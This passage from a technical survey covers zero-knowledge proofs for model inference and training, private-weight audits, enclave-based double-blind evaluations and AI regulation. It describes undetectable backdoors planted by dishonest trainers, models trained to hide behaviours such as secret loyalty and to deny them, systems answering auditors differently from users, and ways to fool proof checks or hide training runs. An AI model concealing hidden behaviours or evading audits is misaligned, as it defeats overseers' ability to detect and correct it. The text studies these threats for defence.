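| ZK-DeepSeek (November 2025) | One matrix product for 24 tokens | 3.7 million of 671 billion | 57 hours | 32–36 KB | 0.3 s |
| DeepProve (2026) | A whole answer | 124 million | 0.34 s per token at best | – | 1–3.7 s |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Generated tokens | 31 billion | 0.019 s per token | 5–8 MB | – |
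| FlashProve-Next (November 2026) | Samples of the computation behind one answer | 0.6 billion | 450 s | 8 MB | 0.01 s |
| Kaizen (2024) | One training step | 10 million | 882 s | 1.6 MB | 0.13 s |
| ZkAudit (2024) | One training step | 3.5 million | 328 s | 9 KB | 0.006 s |
| VeriLoRA (measured in 2026) | One fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 327 s | – | 14–31% of proving time |
| zkLLMPoT (October 2026) | A finished model's score on 512 tokens | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s | 18–21 MB | 0.4 s |
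| zkLLMPoT (October 2026) | The same | 13 billion | 131 s | – | under 0.5 s |

The 57 hours reported in ZK-DeepSeek are for proving a matrix product that takes 88 million ordinary multiplications, which a graphics chip finishes in a tiny fraction of a second. About 95% of that time went into proofs about the weight matrix. Wang proposes reusing these proofs, which would leave about two and a half hours for each new input. But Wang's check, a close relative of Freivalds' test, builds its random vectors from powers of one random number, so reuse is safe only if the prover cannot learn that number before committing to the answer.

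Other inference provers have become much faster. *Sable* (2026) compares them by time per parameter and token. By that measure, zkLLM takes 30.2 trillionths of a second and the 2026 system FlashProve takes 0.56, counting only the parameters that each token uses. Sable's own prover takes between 0.48 and 0.75 on a 32-billion-parameter model, partly because it runs on a newer chip, but it does not yet hide anything. Attestable's speed works out to 0.61, which is believable because it is close to FlashProve's and Sable's. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable called its results "alpha", that they applied to texts of up to 16,000 tokens, and that outsiders could not rerun the test at launch.

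Even the fast provers add a lot of work. According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to prove the processing of a prompt as an eight-chip server takes to process it. An enclave gives similar assurance with a slowdown of perhaps a few per cent, if the user trusts the hardware.

Proofs for short texts take longer per token because much of the work concerns the weights and is the same for any text. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that DeepProve took 104 seconds for 16 tokens on the smallest GPT-2, nearly 20 times its best time per token. Lengthening the text from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied the time by only about 1.8. Times also depend heavily on how researchers run the software. On the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM, while Xia and colleagues measured 48 seconds with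 a 2,048-token prompt.

### Why proving takes so long

AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers quickly, but a proof based on elliptic curves uses numbers of about 256 bits, so each multiplication takes many smaller ones. The prover has to account for every intermediate value as well as the weights. Xia and colleagues report that proving one LoRA step for a seven-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 TB of graphics memory in total. The proof can run on an 80 GB chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

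In measurements of VeriLoRA, some proving times stayed constant while others grew with the length of the input. For the seven-billion-parameter model, proving that the prover used the committed weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048. The same work for intermediate values grew from 6 to 55 seconds over the same range. The 13-billion-parameter step in the table needs at least 45 GB of memory, so it ran on an 80 GB chip but would not fit on a 40 GB one.

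Giving up some secrecy can save nearly all of this work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method in which the host commits to all its activations in about 6 milliseconds, then opens those along a path through the network, together with the weights that connect them. The verifier checks the path in 12 milliseconds. But roughly half of each 3.4 MB proof consists of weights and the hashes that authenticate them. At 16 bits per weight, a customer could in the best case collect a seven-billion-parameter model in about 8,000 checks.

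### Is it the model that users get?

A proof about an integer model doesn't automatically apply to the floating-point model used to serve users. The two can produce different tokens when two candidates are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer then diverges. Song points out that an honest provider would sometimes be unable to prove its own answer. Whether a proof fails depends on hidden activations, so a customer who sees enough failures learns something about them, even if every completed proof is perfectly zero-knowledge.

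Song's system avoids the integer model by recording the numbers from the real floating-point computation and checking randomly chosen blocks of it, allowing for the rounding error of each operation. This leaves ordinary serving unchanged, but the guarantee is weaker. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Reducing that share to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, and proving takes about 6.6 times as much work.

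Song argues that the default is enough for common kinds of cheating, because a provider that switches to a smaller model gets nearly every block wrong. However, a provider could escape detection by setting the internal values for earlier text to zero partway through the model. This could avoid about 70% of the work of reading a prompt, and few blocks would look wrong. Song considers this too exotic to defend against, since it would make sense only as a way to fool this check. A provider under commercial pressure might still find it worthwhile, though nobody has measured how much it would damage the answers.

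### Training steps and finished scores

Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters, so proving 10,000 steps would take 102 days. It merges the proofs as it goes, so the final proof stays small and quick to check however long the training was.

Xia and colleagues report that proving a LoRA step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. At the measured 327 seconds per step, proving a short fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take almost four days, which a company might accept for an important model. Proving pre-training is far from practical. If it also took a thousand times as long as the training itself, a proof for Covenant-72B would need about as much hardware time as training Grok 4.

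zkLLMPoT avoids this cost by not proving any training. The name stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training, but the system certifies no training step, only the finished model's score on text that the auditor chooses. The auditor first fixes the measure and the range of acceptable scores. The trainer commits to the weights, and only then does the auditor reveal the text, so the trainer cannot adapt the model to the test. The trainer computes the score, normally the loss, and proves that the committed weights produce it.

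The result applies to a particular set of weights on a particular text. It would be equally valid for a stolen model or one trained on data the trainer had promised not to use. The proof is about an integer copy of the weights, which someone has to link to the model in use.

Liang and colleagues have not yet timed a complete proof for a real model. They estimated their times by benchmarking operations separately on made-up numbers of the right dimensions and adding up the results. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models, though the trainer does this only once. An auditor would need many proofs for a reliable score, because each covers 512 tokens, or about a page of text.

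### Proofs in federated learning

In federated learning, clients may need to prove claims about their data and training, and the server may need to prove that it aggregated their updates correctly. Rizzini and colleagues reviewed 13 systems and concluded that proofs of aggregation are comparatively mature, proofs about data are feasible but rare, and proofs of training require heavy computation and seldom scale to modern models.

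Aggregation has attracted more complete solutions because adding up updates is a simple computation that is easy to express as equations, but even mature systems can still be slow. zkFL, one of the aggregation systems reviewed, took 55 minutes to prove a single round with 32 clients for ResNet-50, an image network of about 25 million parameters. Checking that proof took another 27 minutes.

A commitment to a client's data is much easier to produce than a proof of correct training. In one system, a client working with images of handwritten digits produced the commitment in 26 milliseconds. Rizzini and colleagues rate data commitments four out of five for ease of implementation and proofs of correct training one out of five. Systems that aim to prove training either use toy examples, such as a tiny network that classifies iris flowers, or prove something easier. For instance, VerifBFL proves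 that a client's model reaches a certain accuracy. Proving that an update is small enough is also easier than proving correct training.

Rizzini and colleagues estimate that proving one training step takes about 100 times as much computation as proving inference. Newer results suggest that this ratio is too high for LoRA, since a VeriLoRA step for a 13-billion-parameter model took less than half as long to prove as a single forward pass did with zkLLM in 2024. Rizzini and colleagues also see LoRA as a promising route for federated clients. A 2025 system they cite can prove each fine-tuning step, and also that the data carried the right licence tags and that the client kept to agreed quotas when sampling the data.

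### What a valid proof leaves open

Even if proofs took no time or computation, they would only show that committed numbers are related to one another as claimed. A hospital can commit to false diagnoses and prove that it trained on them correctly. Rizzini and colleagues note that a client can poison a model with carefully chosen examples even when it has committed to them properly and proved every training step. Signatures from the laboratories that produced the records would help, but they would show where the data came from, not whether they are true, as with the weather report in Allen and colleagues' example.

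A commitment also does not show that the owner obtained the data lawfully. A proof can show that every record has a licence tag, but somebody has to decide who may issue the tags. The simplest proof that a trainer excluded a text shows only that no committed record equals it, so a trainer can satisfy the proof by changing one character. A trainer could also start from a model that had already learned the text, unless the proof covers the origin of the initial weights.

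A model trained exactly as declared can be harmful. Someone who trains a model on instructions for making toxins can prove that they followed the declared procedure at every step. To judge whether the model is dangerous, somebody still has to examine the procedure and the data, and test the model's behaviour.

Each proof also discloses the statement it proves, and several such statements together can reveal private data. In ZkAudit, a company publishes commitments to its dataset and weights and proves that the weights came from training on the data. It can then answer an auditor's questions by computing any agreed function of the data or the model and proving that the answer is right. Trial audits included checks for copyright infringement and censorship. Suppose a hospital uses this method to report that it has 412 HIV-positive patients, and 411 excluding those with Anna's postcode and date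 of birth. Neither answer names anyone, but if Anna is the only patient with that postcode and date of birth, the auditor has learned her diagnosis.

The same problem affects questions about the model. Liang and colleagues suggest letting an auditor choose a single text and ask for the model's loss on it, to test whether the model has memorised it. Membership inference also relies on unusually low loss, so an auditor who chooses a patient's record can use the proof to infer whether that record was in the training data. Answering only yes or no reveals less each time, but ten well-chosen questions can still single out one value among 1,000.

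The prover could add noise to its answers and prove that it did so correctly, but the privacy loss still accumulates. If each answer has an epsilon of 0.5, twenty answers can add up to an epsilon of 10, which guarantees very little privacy. Because auditors may share what they learn, someone has to count the questions from all of them together.

Many proofs also reveal the model's architecture. ZkAudit and zkLLMPoT assume that it is public. Song tries to hide details such as the number of layers, but the current version still fixes some coarse dimensions.

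### Backdoors that no test can find

Proofs of training avoid a limit of testing the finished model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

Their first construction hides the secret behaviour from anyone who can only query the model. A valid digital signature hidden in the input triggers the behaviour, much as the training service reveals data only on a signed request. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the part that checks signatures.

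The second construction escapes detection even by a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a simple type of model in which the first layer is fixed random numbers and training adjusts only the last layer. The dishonest trainer draws the random numbers from a slightly skewed distribution, then runs the normal training procedure on the real data. Without the trainer's secret key, nobody can tell these numbers from honestly drawn ones, assuming a certain lattice problem is hard. Anyone with the key can flip the model's answer by changing an input slightly.

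The scores that zkLLMPoT certifies would not reveal this backdoor, because the model does as well on ordinary text or images as one without it. A proof of training could rule the backdoor out, but only if it covers the random numbers. A proof of the training steps alone would pass, because the trainer performed those steps honestly. The trainer and an auditor could generate the random numbers from a joint seed that neither controls, as in proofs of honest noise, and the trainer would then have to prove that the model follows from that seed.

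The second construction has not been extended to large language models, whose training changes every weight. Backdoors in these models may leave detectable traces. But if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no detector can work for every kind of model.

Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, offer a partial alternative that examines only the finished model. Their system proves that no change below a certain size to a particular input would alter a hidden model's classification of it. The proof covers infinitely many altered inputs, which testing could not do, and the system handled a network of 2.9 million parameters in 5 minutes. Such a certificate rules out a backdoor that works through small changes to that input. Failure to get one proves little, however, because honest models can fail too. If honest models of the kind in the second construction always received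 certificates and backdoored ones never did, the certificates would provide the efficient test that the theorem rules out.

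## Audits and regulation of models whose weights stay private

A regulator mainly wants to know whether a model is safe to use and whether its makers trained it lawfully, and proofs and certificates don't show either. An auditor can investigate both by sending the model prompts, looking inside it, or reading the records of how its developer built it. A developer can allow all of this and still keep its weights private, but it must either trust the auditor or find a way to limit what the auditor can take away.

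### What each level of access reveals

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish five levels of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to chosen prompts | Run test sets and search for harmful answers by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities or activations | Guide the search with that information |
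| De facto white-box | Permission to run any procedure on the model, but not to copy it | Use gradients, study activations, fine-tune the model |
| White-box | The weights | The same, and copy the model |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, results of internal tests | Check the data and methods, and aim tests at likely faults |

Outside regulators usually start with black-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes an investigator who arrives after an incident and can learn more only if the model's holder cooperates. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly because the system's answers show how it would behave in practice. That is true only if the system answers auditors as it answers other users, and Bell and colleagues' signature-triggered service shows that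 a system can answer auditors differently.

### Are queries enough?

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that querying a model can reveal faults but cannot rule them out. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token prompts, so an auditor limited to queries has to guess which ones matter. An auditor with the weights can use gradients to find changes to a prompt that move the model closer to a harmful answer. They can also fine-tune the model on a few harmful examples. If a dangerous ability quickly returns, the developer's safety training had only suppressed it.

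Activations can sometimes provide evidence that a model lacks a fault. For example, if no classifier can tell from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is probably not flattering users by adapting to their politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect, and an auditor can try only a limited number of classifiers.

Auditors can use training records to find problems that they could not reliably find by querying the model. For example, researchers who examined widely used public datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Records also show whether a developer knew about a problem and how it responded.

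Later evidence supports only part of this case. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit to it. An AI agent then investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses at the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best black-box tool raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations did worse than the best black-box tool. They helped somewhat on the models easiest to audit, but one of them reduced the agent's success rate to 22.3%.

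These results are a good reason not to assume that more access means a better audit, but they don't refute Casper and colleagues. The study did not test fine-tuning or gradient-guided attacks, which are central to their argument. Also, the agent often failed to use evidence the tools had found, so a better investigator might gain more from the same tools. The most successful "black-box" tool made the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which customers of a chat service normally can't do. So even an auditor who never looks inside the model may need more than public access.

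In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), black-box audits never detected a planted loyalty when the auditors did not know whom it served. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a backdoor can be undetectable even to auditors with access to the weights.

### A private model meets a private test

Auditors also need to keep their tests private. If a developer sees the questions in a safety test, those questions may end up in the next model's training data, by design or by accident, and the test then becomes useless. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods of external evaluation are especially poor at protecting evaluators' privacy. An enclave can in principle protect both sides by running the private test on the private model and releasing only the results.

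OpenMined, a non-profit organisation that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. They used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as harmless stand-ins. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the whole process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing what to run, even though they were all on the same call.

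The first trial with real secrets on both sides took place in 2026, and Google DeepMind announced it that August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The trial tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models, on a protected H100 chip in Google's cloud. The research institute AVERI tested the model first, using unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Singapore's AI Safety Institute followed with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

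*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details of the test. AVERI's prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had processed them before. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers. The paper reports no scores, so it is evidence about the method but not about Gemini's safety.

Google wanted to hide parts of the program that runs Gemini, but hidden code might copy the evaluators' prompts out of the enclave. The plan was to let Google black out those parts while software confirmed that they called only approved functions, none of which could send data out. This did not work because Gemini depended on Google's own closed functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering. The evaluators therefore couldn't inspect all the code, and AVERI accepted this.

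Outsiders also couldn't verify the enclave's operating system by rebuilding an identical copy, because the build requires private signing keys. Google's own services both signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge all these gaps.

They also explain that an enclave's guarantee holds unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. In this trial Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, so the company that was not supposed to see the prompts also controlled the machine that processed them. Physical attacks such as TEE.fail require that kind of control but no help from the manufacturer. Nothing suggests that Google attempted one, and it had little reason to risk its reputation over a few prompts. But the paper's phrase "cryptographic guarantees" is too strong for an arrangement that still depends on Google's good conduct. A cloud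 run by a third party would have been better.

The results apply only to the weights Google loaded. To extend the results to its public service, Google would have to show that the service uses the same weights, for example by publishing a commitment to them and answering users from attested machines.

The trial gave evaluators only black-box access. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test of deeper access by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. Its auditors could record activations inside an enclave while running GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 chips. The enclave added 33% to 38% to the running time during these inspections, compared with 5% to 7% in ordinary use. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service. In their measurements, the inspection tools slowed the model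 more than the enclave did. In one configuration, a run that normally took 0.45 seconds took 1.57 seconds with the tools and 2.17 seconds with both the tools and the enclave. An auditor can easily tolerate this nearly fivefold slowdown.

Giving auditors deeper access makes the weights harder to protect. An auditor who records what enters and leaves a linear layer can solve for its weights once they have as many independent tokens as the layer has inputs, perhaps a few thousand. Casper and colleagues warn that some internal information allows this kind of reconstruction, and want a procedure for developers to object to particular requests. They also suggest inviting auditors to the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors visit power plants, and binding them by the confidentiality rules that apply to financial auditors. Pour Demain's design restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave.

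Homomorphic encryption could replace the enclave in some audits. At Bel-0's speed, 1,000 answers of 200 tokens would take about 33 hours, which is acceptable for an audit. Encryption would hide the test from the developer, but on its own it would not show which model the developer ran, and nobody can yet prove an encrypted computation of that size at a practical speed. zkLLMPoT proves that the committed model produced the score, but the developer sees the test, so the auditor can't safely reuse the test.

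### A model that nobody can inspect

In all these trials, a developer held the model and could agree to the audit. Long and colleagues' transforms are meant to keep a model split among strangers so that nobody ever holds all of it. Long and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents anyone from inspecting or disabling the weights, and could help people run harmful services without fear of takedown. They propose that a diverse group of participants jointly monitor the model's behaviour and enforce rules on its use, and that the system continuously publish metrics that outsiders can check.

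Anyone can monitor the model's behaviour by sending it prompts, but this provides only black-box evidence. To notice misuse by customers, the group would also have to read their prompts, which would reduce their privacy. Published metrics would reveal a sudden loss of quality but not a backdoor, and somebody has to make sure that participants report them honestly.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the proposal. To stop the model, objectors have to withdraw every copy of at least one stage. If they hold half the machines, assigned at random, and each of seven stages has five copies, there is about a 20% chance that they hold all the copies of some stage at a given moment. With sixteen copies of each stage, the chance is about 0.01%. The spare copies that protect the model against machine failures therefore also make it harder for objectors to stop. Participants would also share the model's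 income, which gives them a reason not to object.

An outside authority could in principle stop the model by seizing every copy of one stage, but it would first have to find those copies. Long and colleagues' protocol assigns machines to stages without revealing which stage each machine holds.

An auditor who joins one stage can inspect the model to some extent by recording activations there. The coordinates change about every 30 seconds, which makes a classifier trained on the old activations useless, but the auditor can send the same prompts again, work out the bridge matrix that maps the old coordinates to the new ones, and convert the classifier. An attacker can find the bridge matrix in the same way, so anyone with enough access to inspect the activations properly can also start extracting the model. The organisers could give that access to a trusted auditor or run the inspection in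 an enclave, but both options require trusting someone.

No known run has reached this point. Pluralis could have inspected Pluralis-8B or switched it off at any time, because it held every stage.

### Detection, shutdown and the case for decentralisation

Kryś and colleagues worry that governments will also find it harder to notice large training runs. A developer could split a run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees a suspicious amount of computing, which they call compute structuring. Cloud companies might recognise the regular traffic between the parts, but INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could vary the interval to hide the pattern. To detect such runs, cloud companies would have to share information about their customers, and they currently share little.

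Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can regulate computing power, consider such fears overstated. They told Transformer, in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train frontier models, even when that capacity is spread over many sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases and the construction of cables between sites. The article adds that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, needs less communication between machines and could weaken this argument. INTELLECT-2 has already shown that scattered machines can do much of this work. But the largest open training runs are still roughly a thousand times smaller than Grok 4's, which supports Heim and Pilz's view for now.

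Shutting down a model is a separate problem, because a model may be small by frontier standards and still do harm. Kryś and colleagues point out that even models with published weights usually need data centres to serve many users, which gives authorities somewhere to intervene. A peer-to-peer network of private machines might not give them such a place.

They also see benefits in decentralisation. People and companies hold far more data, such as conversations and readings from cars, than the public web contains, and they might let a model train on it if it never left their possession. Countries could train a model together without sending data across borders. Collective ownership of models could also keep a few companies from controlling a technology that everyone depends on. The benefit for private data is mostly potential so far, since Covenant-72B used public text and Pluralis-8B sent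 activations to strangers. The argument about power is stronger, but it supports runs that publish their weights more than runs whose operators keep them.

Advocates of open weights can also point out that open weights make most of the measures in this section unnecessary. Anyone can download the model, study its activations, fine-tune it and publish what they find, without the developer's permission. But nobody can recall the model, and Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost completely removed its safeguards. A company that keeps its weights private can correct a fault, block a dangerous user or withdraw the model. It can also earn back the cost of training. However, the public then has to rely on whatever the company allows auditors to see. If a model's weights were split up so that nobody could collect them all, outsiders could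 not examine the model and no owner could withdraw it, so it would lack the main safety advantages of both open and private weights.

### The rules in December 2026

The first question under European law is whether the model itself counts as personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models store no personal data, only statistical relations between tokens. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national authorities, set a stricter test in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting such data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant for any means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Developers must document that their model meets this test, including how it resists attacks such as membership inference. An authority may in some cases order a developer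 to delete an unlawfully trained model.

Keeping weights secret makes extracting personal data from the model less likely, which strengthens the claim that the model is anonymous. It also prevents outsiders from checking that claim, although data protection authorities can demand information and access to equipment. In a pipeline, whether the weights count as personal data may differ between participants. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that whether coded data are personal for a recipient depends on whether that recipient could reasonably identify the people concerned. No court has applied this reasoning to a split model, but it suggests that a middle stage might not be personal data for its host, while all the stages together are personal data for the operator.

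Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used for training. Under the Commission's template, the summary must list the main datasets and, for text collected from the web, the top 10% of domains by volume. Small companies may list fewer domains. Providers must also keep technical documentation for the authorities. Those that publish their weights under a free licence are generally exempt from keeping this documentation, but they must still publish the summary. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

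The summary does not require anyone to reveal weights or individual records, so it does little to compromise privacy. But a reader can't tell whether a company has left something out, so the summary also proves little. The Commission can also request access to a model through an interface or other technical means, and may appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

The duties that apply to a decentralised run under the EU AI Act depend on how much computing was used to train the model. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a language model normally counts as general-purpose above 10²³ FLOP. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes a "systemic risk" and adds duties to test for and reduce serious dangers. Covenant-72B used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the first threshold but only a twentieth of the second. Pluralis-8B fell below both. The Act counts the computing behind the whole model, so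 splitting a run among cloud companies does not change these duties, though it may hide that they apply.

In the United States, the main new commitments are voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a White House accord on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). On 3 December the White House announced deadlines, which Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for internal controls are due, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance.

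Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The dated commitments also don't specify the auditors' level of access, so a company could meet its commitment to hire an auditor while providing only a chat interface. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight. The companies will presumably also pay their auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) examines the risks of this arrangement and some alternatives. It also proposes graded levels of assurance, which would at least let the public see how thorough an audit had been. The standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' secrets, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

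### Who answers for a run with no owner?

All these rules depend on someone being in charge. The AI Act places its duties on the provider, the person or organisation that develops a model and puts it on the market. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider of a consortium's model is usually the coordinator or the consortium itself. Pluralis-8B had an obvious coordinator, and Covenant-72B had developers who ran the project and published the result. Existing law can therefore deal with existing training runs, at least when the people responsible are within its reach.

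A fully peer-to-peer run would be harder to regulate, because the people who wrote the software may have left and each host may know only its own stage. Data protection law offers one possible answer. Parties who jointly decide why and how to process personal data are jointly responsible, and the Court of Justice has held that they need not all have access to the data. A host who votes on the training data or the rules of the run could therefore be jointly responsible. Someone who only rents out a graphics card might not be, and pursuing hundreds of such people in dozens of countries would be impractical anyway.

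The most promising target for regulation is whoever sells access. Long and colleagues want these models to earn money for their participants, so customers have to pay somebody or something, and businesses especially will want a supplier they can identify. A regulator could require that supplier to accept the provider's duties before selling to the public. This would not reach services that are free or paid for anonymously. The supplier would also be responsible for a model it might be unable to inspect, so it could not honestly promise much about the model's safety. To go further, legislators would have to require that some accountable party can assemble the model or stop it, which would forbid the property that Long and colleagues are trying to achieve.

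### States checking one another

Governments that agree to limit dangerous training would each want evidence that the others were keeping the agreement, but none would hand its best model to a rival. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an influential proposal for checking compliance. Data-centre chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and inspectors would read the fingerprints from randomly chosen chips. The inspected side would then have to produce a training record that accounts for each fingerprint and show that the training run obeyed the rules.

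Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden run used 1% of a country's chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one chip from that run 95% of the time. The two sides could check a training record without revealing the weights by repeating parts of the training in a data centre that both trust and releasing only the verdict. The known attacks on proof-of-learning would matter, because a state has far more resources for faking a record than a dishonest worker does.

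The chips must record accurately even though the inspected state owns them. The state can open them in its own laboratories, so attacks like WireTap and TEE.fail are a more serious threat than in a commercial audit. Shavit's plan therefore also tracks chips from the factory, to prevent a state from stockpiling unregistered ones. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues combine security features in chips with separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers, so that defeating one safeguard would not be enough to evade verification. They warn that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices.

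Decentralised training exposes a gap in these plans. Shavit's plan deliberately excludes consumer devices to protect privacy, but Pluralis-8B was trained mostly on consumer graphics cards. At its peak, Folding@home could have passed the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk within a hundred days, although its machines were not suited to training a single large model. However, a government could not easily run such a project in secret, because it would have to recruit many strangers, and a rival's inspectors could join as participants.
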